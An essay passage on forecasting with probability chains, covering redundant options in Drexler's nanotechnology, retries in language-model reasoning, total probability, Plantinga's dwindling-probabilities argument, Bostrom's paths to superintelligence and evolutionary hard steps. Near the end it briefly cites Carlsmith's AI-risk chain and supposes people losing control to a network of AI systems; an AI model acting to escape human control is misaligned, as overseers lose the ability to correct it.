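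Kaufman also denied having wanted a low answer. He had hoped that cryonics would work, and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded a threshold he set in advance. He did admit to a mistake in his first version, which allowed for unnamed problems in so many places that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". Thirteen stages, each with a 10% chance of some other problem, are enough to produce that figure. He corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still objected to the model.

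Kaufman pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of failure, and asked readers for more examples of success or failure. His own example of success was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, putting something in the basket and paying. He wrote that multiplying estimates for each step does much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gave no figures. A reader of the essay on decomposition made a similar claim about sport, where the chance of winning the World Cup depends on the chance of winning each match.

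Sales funnels and football differ from the forecasts that Yudkowsky attacked because their steps can be measured. A shop can count how many of the people who filled a basket went on to pay. That share is already conditional on the earlier steps, so nobody has to imagine how these customers differ from ordinary visitors. A football forecaster can learn from thousands of earlier matches, and a team that reaches the final must win it to take the cup. Silver had only a few contests since 1972 to learn from, and Carlsmith had no earlier cases. Funnels and football show that the arithmetic works when the steps are well measured, which Yudkowsky hardly disputes, but they provide little evidence about whether people can supply good enough numbers by judgment.

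But forecasters who give up chains still need judgment. As one reader of the essay noted, every decomposition stops at parts that nobody splits further. Each step in a chain is therefore a direct estimate, and forecasters are only choosing which events to estimate directly. That reader expected the best choice to depend on the question. Splitting clearly helps someone estimate the mass of the Earth, because she may know its size and the density of rock but have no feeling for the total. It helps less when people know as little about the parts as about the whole, as the estimates of Argentine immigrants showed.

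A forecaster can also make both estimates and look for the source of any difference. Someone who gave the median answers about Seattle would trace the gap between 2.5% and 18% to her 12% for cold weather given rain. She could then look up how cold rainy November days in Seattle usually are and correct whichever figure was wrong.

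## Several options for each component

An engineer who needs a pump usually knows of several kinds that might do the job, and she is stuck only if none of them works. If she takes one particular pump, one particular motor and one particular sensor and multiplies their chances, she gets the probability that a single design works. To find the probability that some design works, she must first use the at-least-one formula to combine the options for each part, and only then multiply:

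P(some combination works) = P(at least one option works for part 1) × P(at least one option works for part 2) × …

The flat-owner did this when she widened "the bank lends the money" to "the buyer finds the money". Her estimate rose only from 61% to 65%, because the bank was likely to lend anyway. The rise is far greater when every part has many options and none of them is very likely to work.

### Drexler's five subsystems

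The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed making products with molecular machinery that would position molecules to within about the width of an atom, and he worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody could build such machinery, so an obvious objection was that one hidden error in the design might make all the work worthless. Freitas and Merkle answer this objection with an example of Drexler's in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

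A small machine needs five subsystems: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Engineers have ten options for each one, and each option has an independent 50% chance of working. All ten motors fail with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the chance that at least one works is about 99.9%. The same is true of the other four subsystems, and the chance that all five have a working option is

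(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ = 0.995

If each option has a 50% chance of working, an engineer who commits to one option for each of five subsystems has only a 0.5⁵, or 3%, chance of a working machine. With ten options for each subsystem, there are 100,000 possible combinations, and on average one in 32 will work. She can therefore be almost sure that a working machine is possible without knowing which combination it is. An appendix on method in *Nanosystems* has the heading "Unique answers (and confidence from 'uncertainty')", which fits this reasoning.

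The table shows how the chance for all five subsystems depends on the number of options and on how good they are.

| Chance that each option works | 1 option per subsystem | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 51% | 85% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 2.8% | 14% | 57% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.15% | 1.2% | 12% |

With ten options per component at 10% each, success is still more than 10,000 times as likely as with a single design, but it remains unlikely. The near certainty in Drexler's example therefore depends as much on each option's 50% chance as on the number of options.

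It also depends on every subsystem having alternatives. If engineers know only one way to make the gas-tight wall, the total falls from 99.5% to just under 50%, and extra motors won't raise it. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter that Drexler and his co-authors wrote in 1991, describes a real example. According to the physicist David Miller, an advanced chip project at the American company TRW in the early 1980s depended on one German firm cooling its glass lenses slowly enough, which the firm couldn't do.

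### Interchangeable parts and complete designs

Suppose that ten teams each draw up a complete machine instead, and that each team's parts fit only its own machine. There are still fifty parts, each with a 50% chance of working. But every machine now needs all five of its own parts, so it has a 1 in 32 chance, and the probability that at least one of the ten works is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰ = 0.27

It would take 168 such designs, with 840 parts between them, to reach 99.5%.

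The complete designs do so much worse because a single bad part makes the whole machine fail, even if the other four are good. If one team has a good motor and a bad pump, and another has a bad motor and a good pump, both machines fail. An engineer who could combine the first team's motor with the second team's pump would have a working pair.

Reliability engineers, who design systems to keep working when parts fail, have long preferred spare parts to spare systems for this reason. Griffith (1997), in *Some Redundancy Results for Continuum Structure Functions*, states the theorem behind the preference and credits it to Barlow and Proschan. Let x list which original parts work, let y list which spares work, and let φ be 1 if the system works with a given set of working parts and 0 if it doesn't. Then

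φ(x or y) ≥ the larger of φ(x) and φ(y)

The left side pools the parts, so each position in the system works if either the original or the spare works. On the right, the engineer has two complete systems and needs one of them to work. Every position that works in either complete system also works when the parts are pooled. The theorem assumes that repairing a part never makes the system fail, so pooling can't do worse. The two arrangements always give the same result only if the system needs just one working part in total, which is the opposite extreme from a machine that needs five different parts.

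The inequality holds for each pattern of working and broken parts, so it doesn't require the parts to be independent. *Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems* (You and Li, 2025) proves a matching result for the lifetime of a system whose parts differ and depend on each other. *Generalization of an engineering principle* (1992) extends the theorem to spares that differ from the original parts. This is closer to Drexler's case, because his ten motors are ten different ideas for a motor. Dependence can still reduce the advantage, and the 99.5% figure assumes independence.

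The theorem assumes that a spare fits wherever the original did. This may be false in a new kind of machine, because one motor may need more power than some of the power supplies can give, or may leak a gas that ruins the vacuum. Freitas and Merkle warn about this with the example of a team building a flying machine without a common plan. One person designs helicopter blades, another designs aeroplane wings, and a third tries to propel the craft by exploding dynamite behind it. A mixture of helicopter and aeroplane parts might not fly, even though both kinds of aircraft do.

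Compatibility may be only partial, however. Suppose the fifty parts fall into families, and parts from the same family fit each other but not parts from other families.

| Families | Options per subsystem in each family | Chance that some machine works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 98% |
| 5 | 2 | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 27% |

Splitting the parts between two incompatible standards barely lowers the probability of success, because five options per subsystem already give each family an 85% chance of producing a working design. Even with five families, the probability is far higher than with ten complete designs. To seriously weaken Drexler's argument, a critic would therefore have to show that most parts fit only a few of the others, not just that a few parts don't fit together.

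### Minsky's tower of reasoning

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky made a related point about arguments in his foreword to Drexler's earlier book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*. He thought it nearly impossible to predict in detail which technologies would become feasible more than about half a century ahead, and he compared such forecasts to "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". He advised making the tower safer by starting from firm foundations and supporting each important step in several ways before building on it.

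The options here are reasons for believing a step instead of parts for a machine, but the calculation is similar. If an argument has five steps and each depends on a single reason with a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is 17%. With three independent reasons for each step, the chance that every step has at least one sound reason rises to 87%. These percentages measure how well the argument supports its conclusion. A step can still be true when every reason given for it is bad, just as Hooper's unreliable witness could be right.

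It is harder to judge whether reasons are independent than whether motors are. Three arguments that a molecular bearing will turn smoothly may all rely on the same model of friction, which makes them closer to one reason than to three. Minsky also worried that wishes and fears bias people without their knowledge, and a wish can make someone accept several weak arguments as easily as one. He praised Drexler for sensibly showing his ideas to sceptics, but Minsky was hardly a neutral judge of the result, and he later supervised Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991).

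### Finding and building a combination that works

Drexler's 99.5% is the chance that a working combination exists among the 100,000. A forecast that somebody will build the machine by a certain date needs further steps. For example, there might be a 30% chance that anyone pays for a serious search, and if so a 50% chance that the search succeeds in time. The chance of the machine being built by that date is then 0.995 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 15%. These later steps may have options of their own, such as other sources of money, but having many motors to choose from doesn't raise their probabilities.

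Engineers can find a working combination faster if they can test each part by itself. They will then need about two tests per subsystem on average, or ten in all. If they can test only complete machines, each design made from untried parts has a 1 in 32 chance of working, and they can't tell from a failure which part to replace. Designers of a new machine have to find out which parts work, whereas a system with spares can run the original and the spare side by side without anyone knowing in advance which one is good.

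A deadline also reduces the number of options that count, because an option matters to a forecast only if someone will try it in time. If each test takes years and there is time to test only three of the ten options for each subsystem, the chance of a working machine falls from 99.5% to 51%.

Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s, but it needed more precisely machined parts than the workshops of the time could make. Drexler and his co-authors compare it to Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and chain drives, which were also workable in theory but never worked in his lifetime. Freitas and Merkle, however, think that a computer made of electromechanical relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, would have been relatively easy to build. Engineers already knew of relays in the 1830s, and telegraphs used them widely in the 1840s. If Freitas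 and Merkle are right, a good option existed and nobody noticed it. But they are judging with hindsight, and a relay computer would have had practical problems that nobody discovered because nobody tried to build one.

According to the 1991 chapter, people can calculate how molecular machines would behave but can only guess when they will arrive. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that physical law allows the technology but complained that Drexler gave no argument for expecting it suddenly. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no visible acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years, slightly less than his range. He asked experts for better estimates. A reader objected that machine intelligence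 could speed up the work.

### Whether the options are real

Drexler's example assumes a figure of 50% to illustrate the arithmetic. A real forecast needs evidence for each option's figure, and there may be little for an untried part. Freitas and Merkle concede that a molecular manufacturing system would consist mostly of components that nobody can yet build. They propose to study these components with software that modellers first check against known structures. Such checks provide some evidence, but less when a new part differs greatly from the structures tested. An engineer who chooses 50% only because she has no idea whether a part will work has no reason to prefer it to 10%, which would lower Drexler's result to 12%.

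The physicist Richard Jones raised this kind of doubt in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and agreed that Drexler's proposals didn't obviously break any physical law, and that molecule-sized machines are possible, since living cells are full of them. But he objected that many vital components in the book were still "black boxes". Drexler had described what they should do without fully working out how. A black box is a weak candidate for a 50% option because its designer hasn't yet specified anything to test.

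At the scale of molecules, surfaces attract each other strongly and everything shakes with heat. Jones also thought that Drexler's supporters underestimated the problems this would cause for machines made of stiff parts, especially at room temperature. These effects act on the motor, the pump and the sensor alike, so they could make many options fail together.

There was also a gap between existing technology and the proposed machines. Drexler favoured starting with soft materials like those in living cells, but Jones could not see how to get from them to hard ones. Freitas and Merkle favoured starting directly with diamond-like materials. An optimist can count these as two options for the same step. Jones took the disagreement as a sign that neither plan was complete, and concluded that the technology would be much harder to develop than its supporters believed.

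Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, replied below the post that *Nanosystems* provides a basis for several ways of building strong solids, and that for many applications the choice of chemistry makes little difference. Freitas and Merkle go further in their book, writing that if every method of making stiff hydrocarbons failed, engineers could still try the rest of the periodic table.

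Philip Moriarty, a physicist who worked with scanning probe microscopes, disagreed with Phoenix in the same discussion. He thought Drexler was wise to focus on diamond, because diamond coated with hydrogen is one of the few materials with a surface stable enough to modify one site at a time. He expected other materials to run into surface problems like those he had found in Freitas's proposal. If Moriarty is right, the periodic table contains far fewer good options than the number of elements suggests, and several materials may fail for the same reason. Phoenix's reply describes general advantages of precise engineering but doesn't answer his point about surfaces.

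Other replies accuse the critics of misreading Drexler. He told Open Philanthropy that he never proposed a machine that could make any possible object, and that "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popular description. This narrower claim is easier to defend, since engineers could fail to make many materials and still succeed with one. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, argues that Drexler's book had already rigorously addressed the objections in Jones's book, including those about shaking parts and error correction. But answering physics objections on paper leaves a black-box component untested.

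Experiments have supplied little of the missing evidence. In 1990 researchers at IBM used a microscope tip to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's name, though the pattern was stable only near absolute zero. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force to pick up single silicon atoms and put them down again at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki considers this the first proof that Drexler's kind of assembly is possible. Moriarty set a stricter standard, and wrote about two years later that nobody had demonstrated even one assembly step as *Nanosystems* describes it. A well-known 2008 proposal for a set of tools for building with diamond was theoretical, and Rintamaki found no published experiments that directly followed it up.

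According to Rintamaki, by the spring of 2024 nobody had used this method to build a motor, the first item in Drexler's example, or an assembler, the machine that would make the others. Jones was therefore right to doubt the timetable of Phoenix's organisation, which had called a working fabricator plausible within a decade at the time of Jones's post. Rintamaki's account of slow progress is more credible because he hopes the technology will work and was planning experiments of his own. He blames the delay largely on lost funding and a bad scientific reputation. If he is right, engineers have not tried most of the options, so the lack of results is weak evidence about whether they would work, but much stronger evidence about how soon anyone is likely to find out.

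### Repeated attempts at one step

A second attempt at a step can serve the same purpose as a second option. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, study this with language models that have to solve several subproblems. If the model starts the whole task again after every failure, a single run has to get all the answers right. If it can keep correct answers, it need only solve each subproblem once. Let a₁ and a₂ be the chances of solving two subproblems in one attempt, and let K be the number of attempts, with K at least 2. If all attempts are independent, then

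1 − (1 − a₁a₂)ᴷ < [1 − (1 − a₁)ᴷ] × [1 − (1 − a₂)ᴷ]

The left side corresponds to complete designs and the right side to interchangeable parts. With five subproblems, a 50% chance of solving each one per attempt, and ten attempts, the chance of solving all five is 27% if every attempt starts over and 99.5% if correct answers are kept, as in Drexler's example.

The solver needs to recognise correct answers to get this advantage. Suppose a check rejects half of all attempts, but 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong and nothing later repairs them. Over five steps, with up to ten attempts at each, the chance that every answer is correct is 77%. Unlimited attempts would not raise it noticeably, because the solver never retries a wrong answer that has passed the check.

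Over long chains, the check has to be extremely accurate. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chain of 100 steps with at most twelve attempts at each, where half the attempts fail the check and one accepted answer in 5,000 is wrong. The whole chain then succeeds more than 95% of the time. If one accepted answer in 100 were wrong, it would succeed only about 36% of the time. The same problem occurs in human projects when engineers discover a bad component only after building the rest of the machine around it.

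Attempts also have to differ enough for a later one to succeed where an earlier one failed. Liu and colleagues gave eight models pairs of mathematics problems and required both answers to be right in the same run. On average, the models solved 8.2% of the pairs in one run and 33.3% when they had many runs (128 for seven of the models and 32 for the other). If the chance of solving each pair had been 8.2% in every run, the models would have solved about 93% of the pairs with just 32 runs. Some settings differed between the single runs and the repeated ones, but most of the shortfall probably arose because the models could solve some pairs fairly easily and others hardly ever, so repeated runs added little on the hard pairs.

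Finally, the solver must be able to try again. A computer program can retry a calculation in seconds, but a company that has spent its money on a failed factory may be unable to build another. In an election, the rules can also prevent a second attempt. After coming second in Iowa, Trump could not run there again that year, but Silver's third stage also included New Hampshire, which gave him another chance to pass that stage.

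## Several routes to the same outcome

An engineer with ten kinds of pump has ten ways to complete one part of her plan. She may also be able to drop the plan and get the same result from another one with different steps. Multiplying the steps of the first plan gives only the chance of success by that route. For the total probability, a forecaster can divide the future into cases that don't overlap and that between them cover everything, estimate the chance of the outcome in each case, and add:

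P(outcome) = P(case 1) × P(outcome given case 1) + P(case 2) × P(outcome given case 2) + …

Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. For example, a town wants its railway station to reopen within ten years. The main route is a government programme with many stages, and multiplying their probabilities gives a 5% chance of success. If the programme turns the town down, there is still a 10% chance that a property developer pays for the station.

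| Case | Chance of the case | Chance that the station reopens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme pays | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| The programme does not pay | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.5% |

The total is nearly three times the chain's estimate, and about two thirds of it comes from the developer. The town council would therefore gain more from studying the developer than from refining its estimates for the programme. The total would be 19% if the programme's chance were really 10%, but 24% if the developer's chance were really 20%. A second route matters much less when the first is likely to work. If the programme had an 80% chance, the developer would add only two percentage points.

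The developer's 10% is already conditional on the programme having refused, perhaps for a reason that also deters him, such as a small local population.

### Routes that can both succeed

The developer pays only if the programme doesn't, so the council can simply add the two contributions. Suppose the town also applies to two charities for a playground, and either grant would be enough. The first charity has a 30% chance of agreeing, the second has a 20% chance, and there is a 10% chance that both agree. Adding 30% and 20% double-counts the cases in which both agree, so the council has to subtract them once:

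P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4

If the charities decided independently, both would agree 6% of the time and the total would be 44%. The total is lower here because the charities like the same kinds of project. Even without knowing how much the decisions overlap, the council could be sure that the total lies between 30%, the larger of the two chances, and 50%, their sum.

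For three routes, the rule of inclusion and exclusion is:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

The last term adds back the case in which all three succeed, which the earlier terms count three times and then subtract three times. A third charity might have a 10% chance of agreeing, with a 5% chance that it and the first both agree, a 4% chance that it and the second both agree, and a 3% chance that all three agree. The chance that at least one agrees is then 44%, so the third application adds only four percentage points.

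With ten routes, the formula has 1,023 terms, too many to estimate. It is easier to order the routes and estimate how likely each one is to work if all the earlier ones have failed. The first charity refuses 70% of the time, and the second agrees in a seventh of those cases, so the chance that at least one agrees is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, as before.

### Finding the optional steps

A forecaster can look for missing routes by asking, for each step in a chain, whether the outcome could still happen without it. Six steps can succeed or fail in 64 combinations, but she can group these by the first step that fails, which leaves seven cases, including the one in which nothing fails. For each of the other six, she estimates the chance that the outcome happens anyway.

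Silver's last stage for Trump, the convention fight that never took place, was optional in this sense. Suppose that Trump, if he passed the fifth stage, had an even chance of winning an outright majority and avoiding a fight. His chance of getting through the last two stages would then be 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 37.5% instead of 25%, and Silver's total would rise from 1.6% to 2.3%. If Silver's 50% for the last stage already allowed for an uncontested convention, no correction is needed. The optional stage therefore explains very little of the error in his forecast.

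Silver's third stage, doing well in Iowa and New Hampshire, is also optional. Joe Biden came fourth in Iowa and fifth in New Hampshire in 2020 and still won the Democratic nomination.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have argued for more than twenty years about a chain argument whose author said it gives a lower bound. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga, who was defending Christianity, asked how probable its central claims are on the historical evidence alone. He thought that believers know these claims through the work of the Holy Spirit, and he wanted to show that historical research could not replace that work.

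Plantinga introduced the method with an example about a party. Paul has a 90% chance of being there. If he is, Eleonore has a 90% chance of being there too. Vonnie has an 80% chance if Eleonore comes, and Jim has a 95% chance if Vonnie comes. Multiplying these probabilities gives Jim at least a 61.6% chance of being there. Plantinga wrote "equals or exceeds" in his formula and explained in a footnote that Eleonore might come without Paul.

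The product is the chance that all four come, which may be far below the chance that Jim comes. Suppose each of the last three guests has a 50% chance of coming if the guest before them stays away. Eleonore's chance is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. The same calculation gives 76% for Vonnie and 84% for Jim, although Jim is further along the chain.

Plantinga's historical case has six steps, each conditional on the steps above it.

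| Step | Plantinga's estimate |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 90% |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humanity | 90–100% |
| Jesus's teachings could sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 70–90% |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 60–80% |
| God endorsed Jesus's teachings by raising him | 90% |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 70–90% |

The last step covers five further claims, among them that Jesus founded a church, that God has kept it from error and that it teaches the central Christian claims. For simplicity, Plantinga gave the first four a combined probability of 100%. Multiplying the low ends of his ranges gives 21%, and multiplying the midpoints gives about 36%, though he wrote 35%. He considered these estimates generous and concluded that the historical evidence is far from enough to support serious belief. He called the problem the principle of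 dwindling probabilities.

The conclusion doesn't follow from a lower bound alone. Plantinga also needed a reason to think the true figure isn't much higher than 35%.

### Swinburne on omitted routes

Plantinga had modelled his chain on the work of Richard Swinburne, who replied in 2004. Swinburne's *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* raises the objection, among others, that the chain omits some routes to the same conclusion. For example, the church's doctrines might not be a sensible extension of what Jesus taught, and God might have raised Jesus to endorse the church instead of the teachings. The third and fifth steps would then be false, but the Christian claims would still be true. Swinburne admitted that this may not be very probable, but said that such routes should be counted in the total probability and that Plantinga's long discussion could mislead an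 unwary reader about how fast the probability falls.

Swinburne is right about the mathematics, but adding the omitted routes can't make the historical case succeed if Plantinga's numbers are roughly correct. With the midpoints, the main route gives 36%, and there is a 5% chance that God doesn't exist, in which case the Christian claims are false. In the remaining 59% of cases, God exists but some later step fails. For the total to reach 90%, the claims would have to be true in about 91% of those cases. Hardly anyone would expect Christianity to be that likely if, for example, Jesus had not risen from the dead. If the claims are true in 20% of those cases, which is fairly generous, the total is only 48%.

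Swinburne also objected that long arguments in history and science often reach very probable conclusions. In his example, someone checks 90 widgets chosen at random from 100 and finds that all are red. Swinburne put the chance that the other ten are red at about 90%, although this requires ten more successes in a row. Laplace's rule of succession gives the same answer, since 91/92 × 92/93 × … × 100/101 = 91/101, or 90.1%.

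This objection works because the widgets already checked are strong evidence about the rest. It involves no missing route, since all ten widgets have to be red. The steps in Plantinga's chain depend less strongly on each other, and he accounted for some of this dependence by making each step conditional on the ones before. The example shows that a long chain need not have a low probability, but it gives no reason to change any of his six estimates.

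### Evidence that arrives along the way

The other main objection concerns evidence. Timothy McGrew (2004) attacked the structure of Plantinga's argument in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?*, and Swinburne made a similar point. Lydia McGrew, who later took the same side, summarises the objection in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018). She says Plantinga treated the probability of God's existence on general background knowledge as a ceiling for the probability of the resurrection. But the case for the resurrection adds new evidence, such as reports from people who said they had seen Jesus alive, and this evidence can raise the probability of God's existence too.

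Suppose general arguments give a 50% chance that God exists and a 25% chance that God exists and the Christian claims are true. We then learn of historical reports that are 100 times as likely if the Christian claims are true as if they are false. These reports raise the odds on the claims from 1:3 to 100:3, a probability of 97%. That is well above the original 50% for God's existence, which the same reports raise to 98%. A conclusion can therefore become more probable than a necessary step was before the evidence came in, though never more probable than that step is on the same evidence.

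The answer depends on how strong the reports are. According to Lydia McGrew, Swinburne thought there was about a 10% chance of having evidence of this kind if God had become incarnate and about a 0.1% chance otherwise, a ratio of 100 to 1. The philosopher Thomas Crisp, who tried to revive Plantinga's argument in 2009, saw no principled reason to prefer this ratio over 2 to 1 or 5 to 1. The two lower ratios would raise the 25% in the example above to only 40% and 63%, respectively.

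Crisp worried that the mere existence of some god gives no reason to expect reports of a resurrection. Lydia McGrew answered that strong evidence for a claim need not be likely even if the claim is true. A report with a one in a million chance if God exists and a one in a billion chance otherwise would still favour God's existence by a thousand to one. She imagines getting an email about philosophy from a Croatian before she has heard of Croatia. Knowing only that Croatians exist would not have led her to expect the email. If that made it weak evidence that Croatians exist, she argues, people could hardly ever conclude that they had been in contact with anyone.

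She is right about how evidence works. But her claim that the reports would be almost impossible without a miracle is a historical judgment. Someone who thinks fraud, hallucination or storytelling explains the reports fairly well will reject it.

Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, goes further and tries to show that Plantinga's own steps raise the probability of the conclusion. In his example, a sceptic initially gives the Christian claims a probability of 10%. That probability rises to 45% assuming God exists, to 81% assuming God would also make a revelation, and to 91% with the step about Jesus's teachings added. Portugal compares the steps to a knife, fingerprints and a motive, which together can make a murder charge probable even though each was improbable beforehand.

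The comparison fails because detectives have found the knife, whereas Portugal's sceptic has not found out that God exists. The 91% is the probability of the Christian claims if all three steps are true. Portugal's numbers give a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8% chance of that, so this route contributes 0.08 × 0.91, or 7.3%, to their overall probability. The sceptic has learned nothing new, so should still give the claims 10%.

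Plantinga answered McGrew in 2006 with *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities*. The same issue of the journal carried a rejoinder by McGrew and McGrew, *On the historical argument*. William Lane Craig, himself a longtime defender of the historical case, claims in *Problem of dwindling probabilities* that Plantinga came to agree with McGrew and limited his objection to Swinburne's original formulation of the argument.

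The objection about evidence defeats the general principle, because a case that gains evidence as it adds claims need not become less probable. It has less effect on Plantinga's estimate. He had given God's existence at least 90%, and raising the midpoint for that step to 100% would lift his product only from 36% to 38%. The low result comes mostly from the 70% for the resurrection and the two 80% figures for the teachings and the church. Plantinga meant the 70% to take the historical evidence into account, so his critics have to show that the evidence is stronger than he thought. His point that each further claim lowers the probability still holds if the evidence stays fixed and all the claims have to be true.

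### Bostrom's paths to superintelligence

The existence of several routes can also be the main reason to expect an outcome. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described five possible routes to intellects far more capable than people: artificial intelligence, emulation of human brains on computers, biological enhancement, brain-computer links, and better networks and organisations. He argued that having several routes should increase confidence that somebody will eventually succeed, since the others remain open if one is blocked.

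The size of the increase in confidence depends on the chance that another path works if the main one fails. Suppose this chance is 10%. Someone who thinks artificial intelligence has a 70% chance of leading to superintelligence should then put the overall chance of superintelligence at 73%, and someone who starts at 20% should put it at 28%. The argument therefore matters most to people who doubt the main path.

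The paths also have to lead to the same outcome. Bostrom thought brain–computer links were an unlikely source of superintelligence, and that biological enhancement and better organisations might produce only weaker forms of it or help people make progress on the other paths. A forecast about the stronger forms should therefore count fewer than five routes. A forecast with a deadline may have to leave out others, such as genetic selection, which takes at least twenty years to produce an adult.

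Some steps are necessary on every path. If every path requires advanced research to continue for long enough, and there is an 80% chance that it will, the probability of the outcome can't exceed 80%, however many paths there are. Using the law of total probability, the possibilities can be split first into cases with and without continued research, with the paths adding to the total only in the first case.

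### Many chances at one unlikely chain

Even a chain with a tiny probability can produce a likely outcome if it has enough chances to run. Webster (2018), in *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems*, applies this to cancer, which may require several mutations in the same cell. If each of m mutations has a probability p of occurring in a given cell during a lifetime, and a tissue has n such cells, then

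P(cancer) = 1 − (1 − pᵐ)ⁿ

If each of five mutations has a 1% chance of occurring, any one cell has a one in ten billion chance of acquiring all five. A tissue of a billion cells has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such cell. Multiplying along the chain gives the correct probability for one cell, but not for the whole tissue. The tissue figure assumes that the cells mutate independently, although they share one person's genes and habits, such as smoking.

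Webster also considers systems that can fail in different ways, each with its own series of steps. At any moment, the overall failure rate is the sum of the rates for all the routes. If a machine fails from corrosion at a rate of 4% a year, from wear at 1% and from electrical faults at 0.5%, its overall rate is 5.5%. When one route is much faster than the others, the forecaster can ignore the rest and lose little accuracy. But the fastest route may differ between individual machines or patients, so a route that is negligible for most can still be the main danger for some.

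### Innovations that happened only once

People looking back at an outcome usually see only the route that led to it. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, humans should have appeared earlier, and if it usually took much more, most planets would never have intelligent observers and the few that did would tend to get them late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that human evolution had included one or two "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

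In the simplest version of this model, n hard steps take an average of n/(n + 1) of the available time on planets where they all occur. If humans arrived halfway through Earth's habitable period, that fits one hard step. Later research suggested that Earth will stay habitable for only one to two billion more years. Humans would then have arrived 70 to 80% of the way through, which fits three or four steps better. Other authors looked for these steps among innovations that seem to have happened only once.

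*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. It argues that an innovation seen only once need not have been improbable, because the first success may have prevented others.

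Suppose twenty lineages each have a 10% chance of acquiring a trait. The chance that at least one acquires it is 88%. If the first to do so takes over all the available food or space, biologists will later find a single origin. They would also find a single origin if each lineage had only a 0.1% chance and one had been lucky, so the finding gives them no reason to prefer either explanation. If the lineages couldn't block each other, a single origin would favour the 0.1% figure by about three to one, because a 10% chance would often have produced two or more origins.

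Such blocking may have happened with photosynthesis. The first microbes to release oxygen could have outcompeted any rivals before the rivals' chemistry had fully evolved. Life may have prevented a second origin of life more directly, since the oxygen it released destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began. Humans may also have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers disagree about this.

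Evidence of other successes may have disappeared. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of three living species of photosynthetic *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second case.

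Mills and colleagues also give a different explanation for the timing Carter noted. The early Earth may have been unsuitable for complex cells and animals, which could not have evolved until the environment changed. Humans would then have appeared late even if each step was likely once conditions allowed it.

These arguments weaken the case that something was improbable because it originated only once, but they don't show that its probability was high. Blocking is also disputed as an explanation for some of the candidates. Two biologists whom Mills and colleagues cite called it ecologically naive to suppose that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove similar lineages to extinction. Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

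### Missing routes compared with dependence

The critic who stressed the assumptions that steps share also thinks people make too much of the routes that a chain leaves out. The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of steps, but the critic argues that in most disputed forecasts, if the conclusion is true, it is fairly likely that all the premises are too. In Carlsmith's chain, the critic found only one clear exception, the premise that safe systems are much harder to build. People might lose control to a large network of AI systems even if each system were safe by itself.

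A forecaster can turn this into a number. If the steps suffice for the outcome, then

P(outcome) = P(all the steps) / P(all the steps given the outcome)

She imagines that the outcome has happened and asks how likely it is that every listed step happened too. If the answer is 80%, the total is 1.25 times the product, and if it is 10%, the total is ten times as large as the product. In the station example, the answer is 5/14.5, or 34%. Carlsmith adds one or two percentage points for other routes, which implies an answer of roughly 70 to 85% and agrees with the critic.

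Dependence between steps has more effect than alternative routes when the steps are all necessary but share a cause. The developer needed all six permits, so considering other routes would not have changed her estimate, but overlooking the mayor's influence made it seventeen times too low. For Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1%, the two corrections may be about equally large. Accounting for a shared belief in sudden jumps, as in the earlier example, raised it to 6.4%, and his own allowance for other routes would raise it to between 6.1% and 7.1%.

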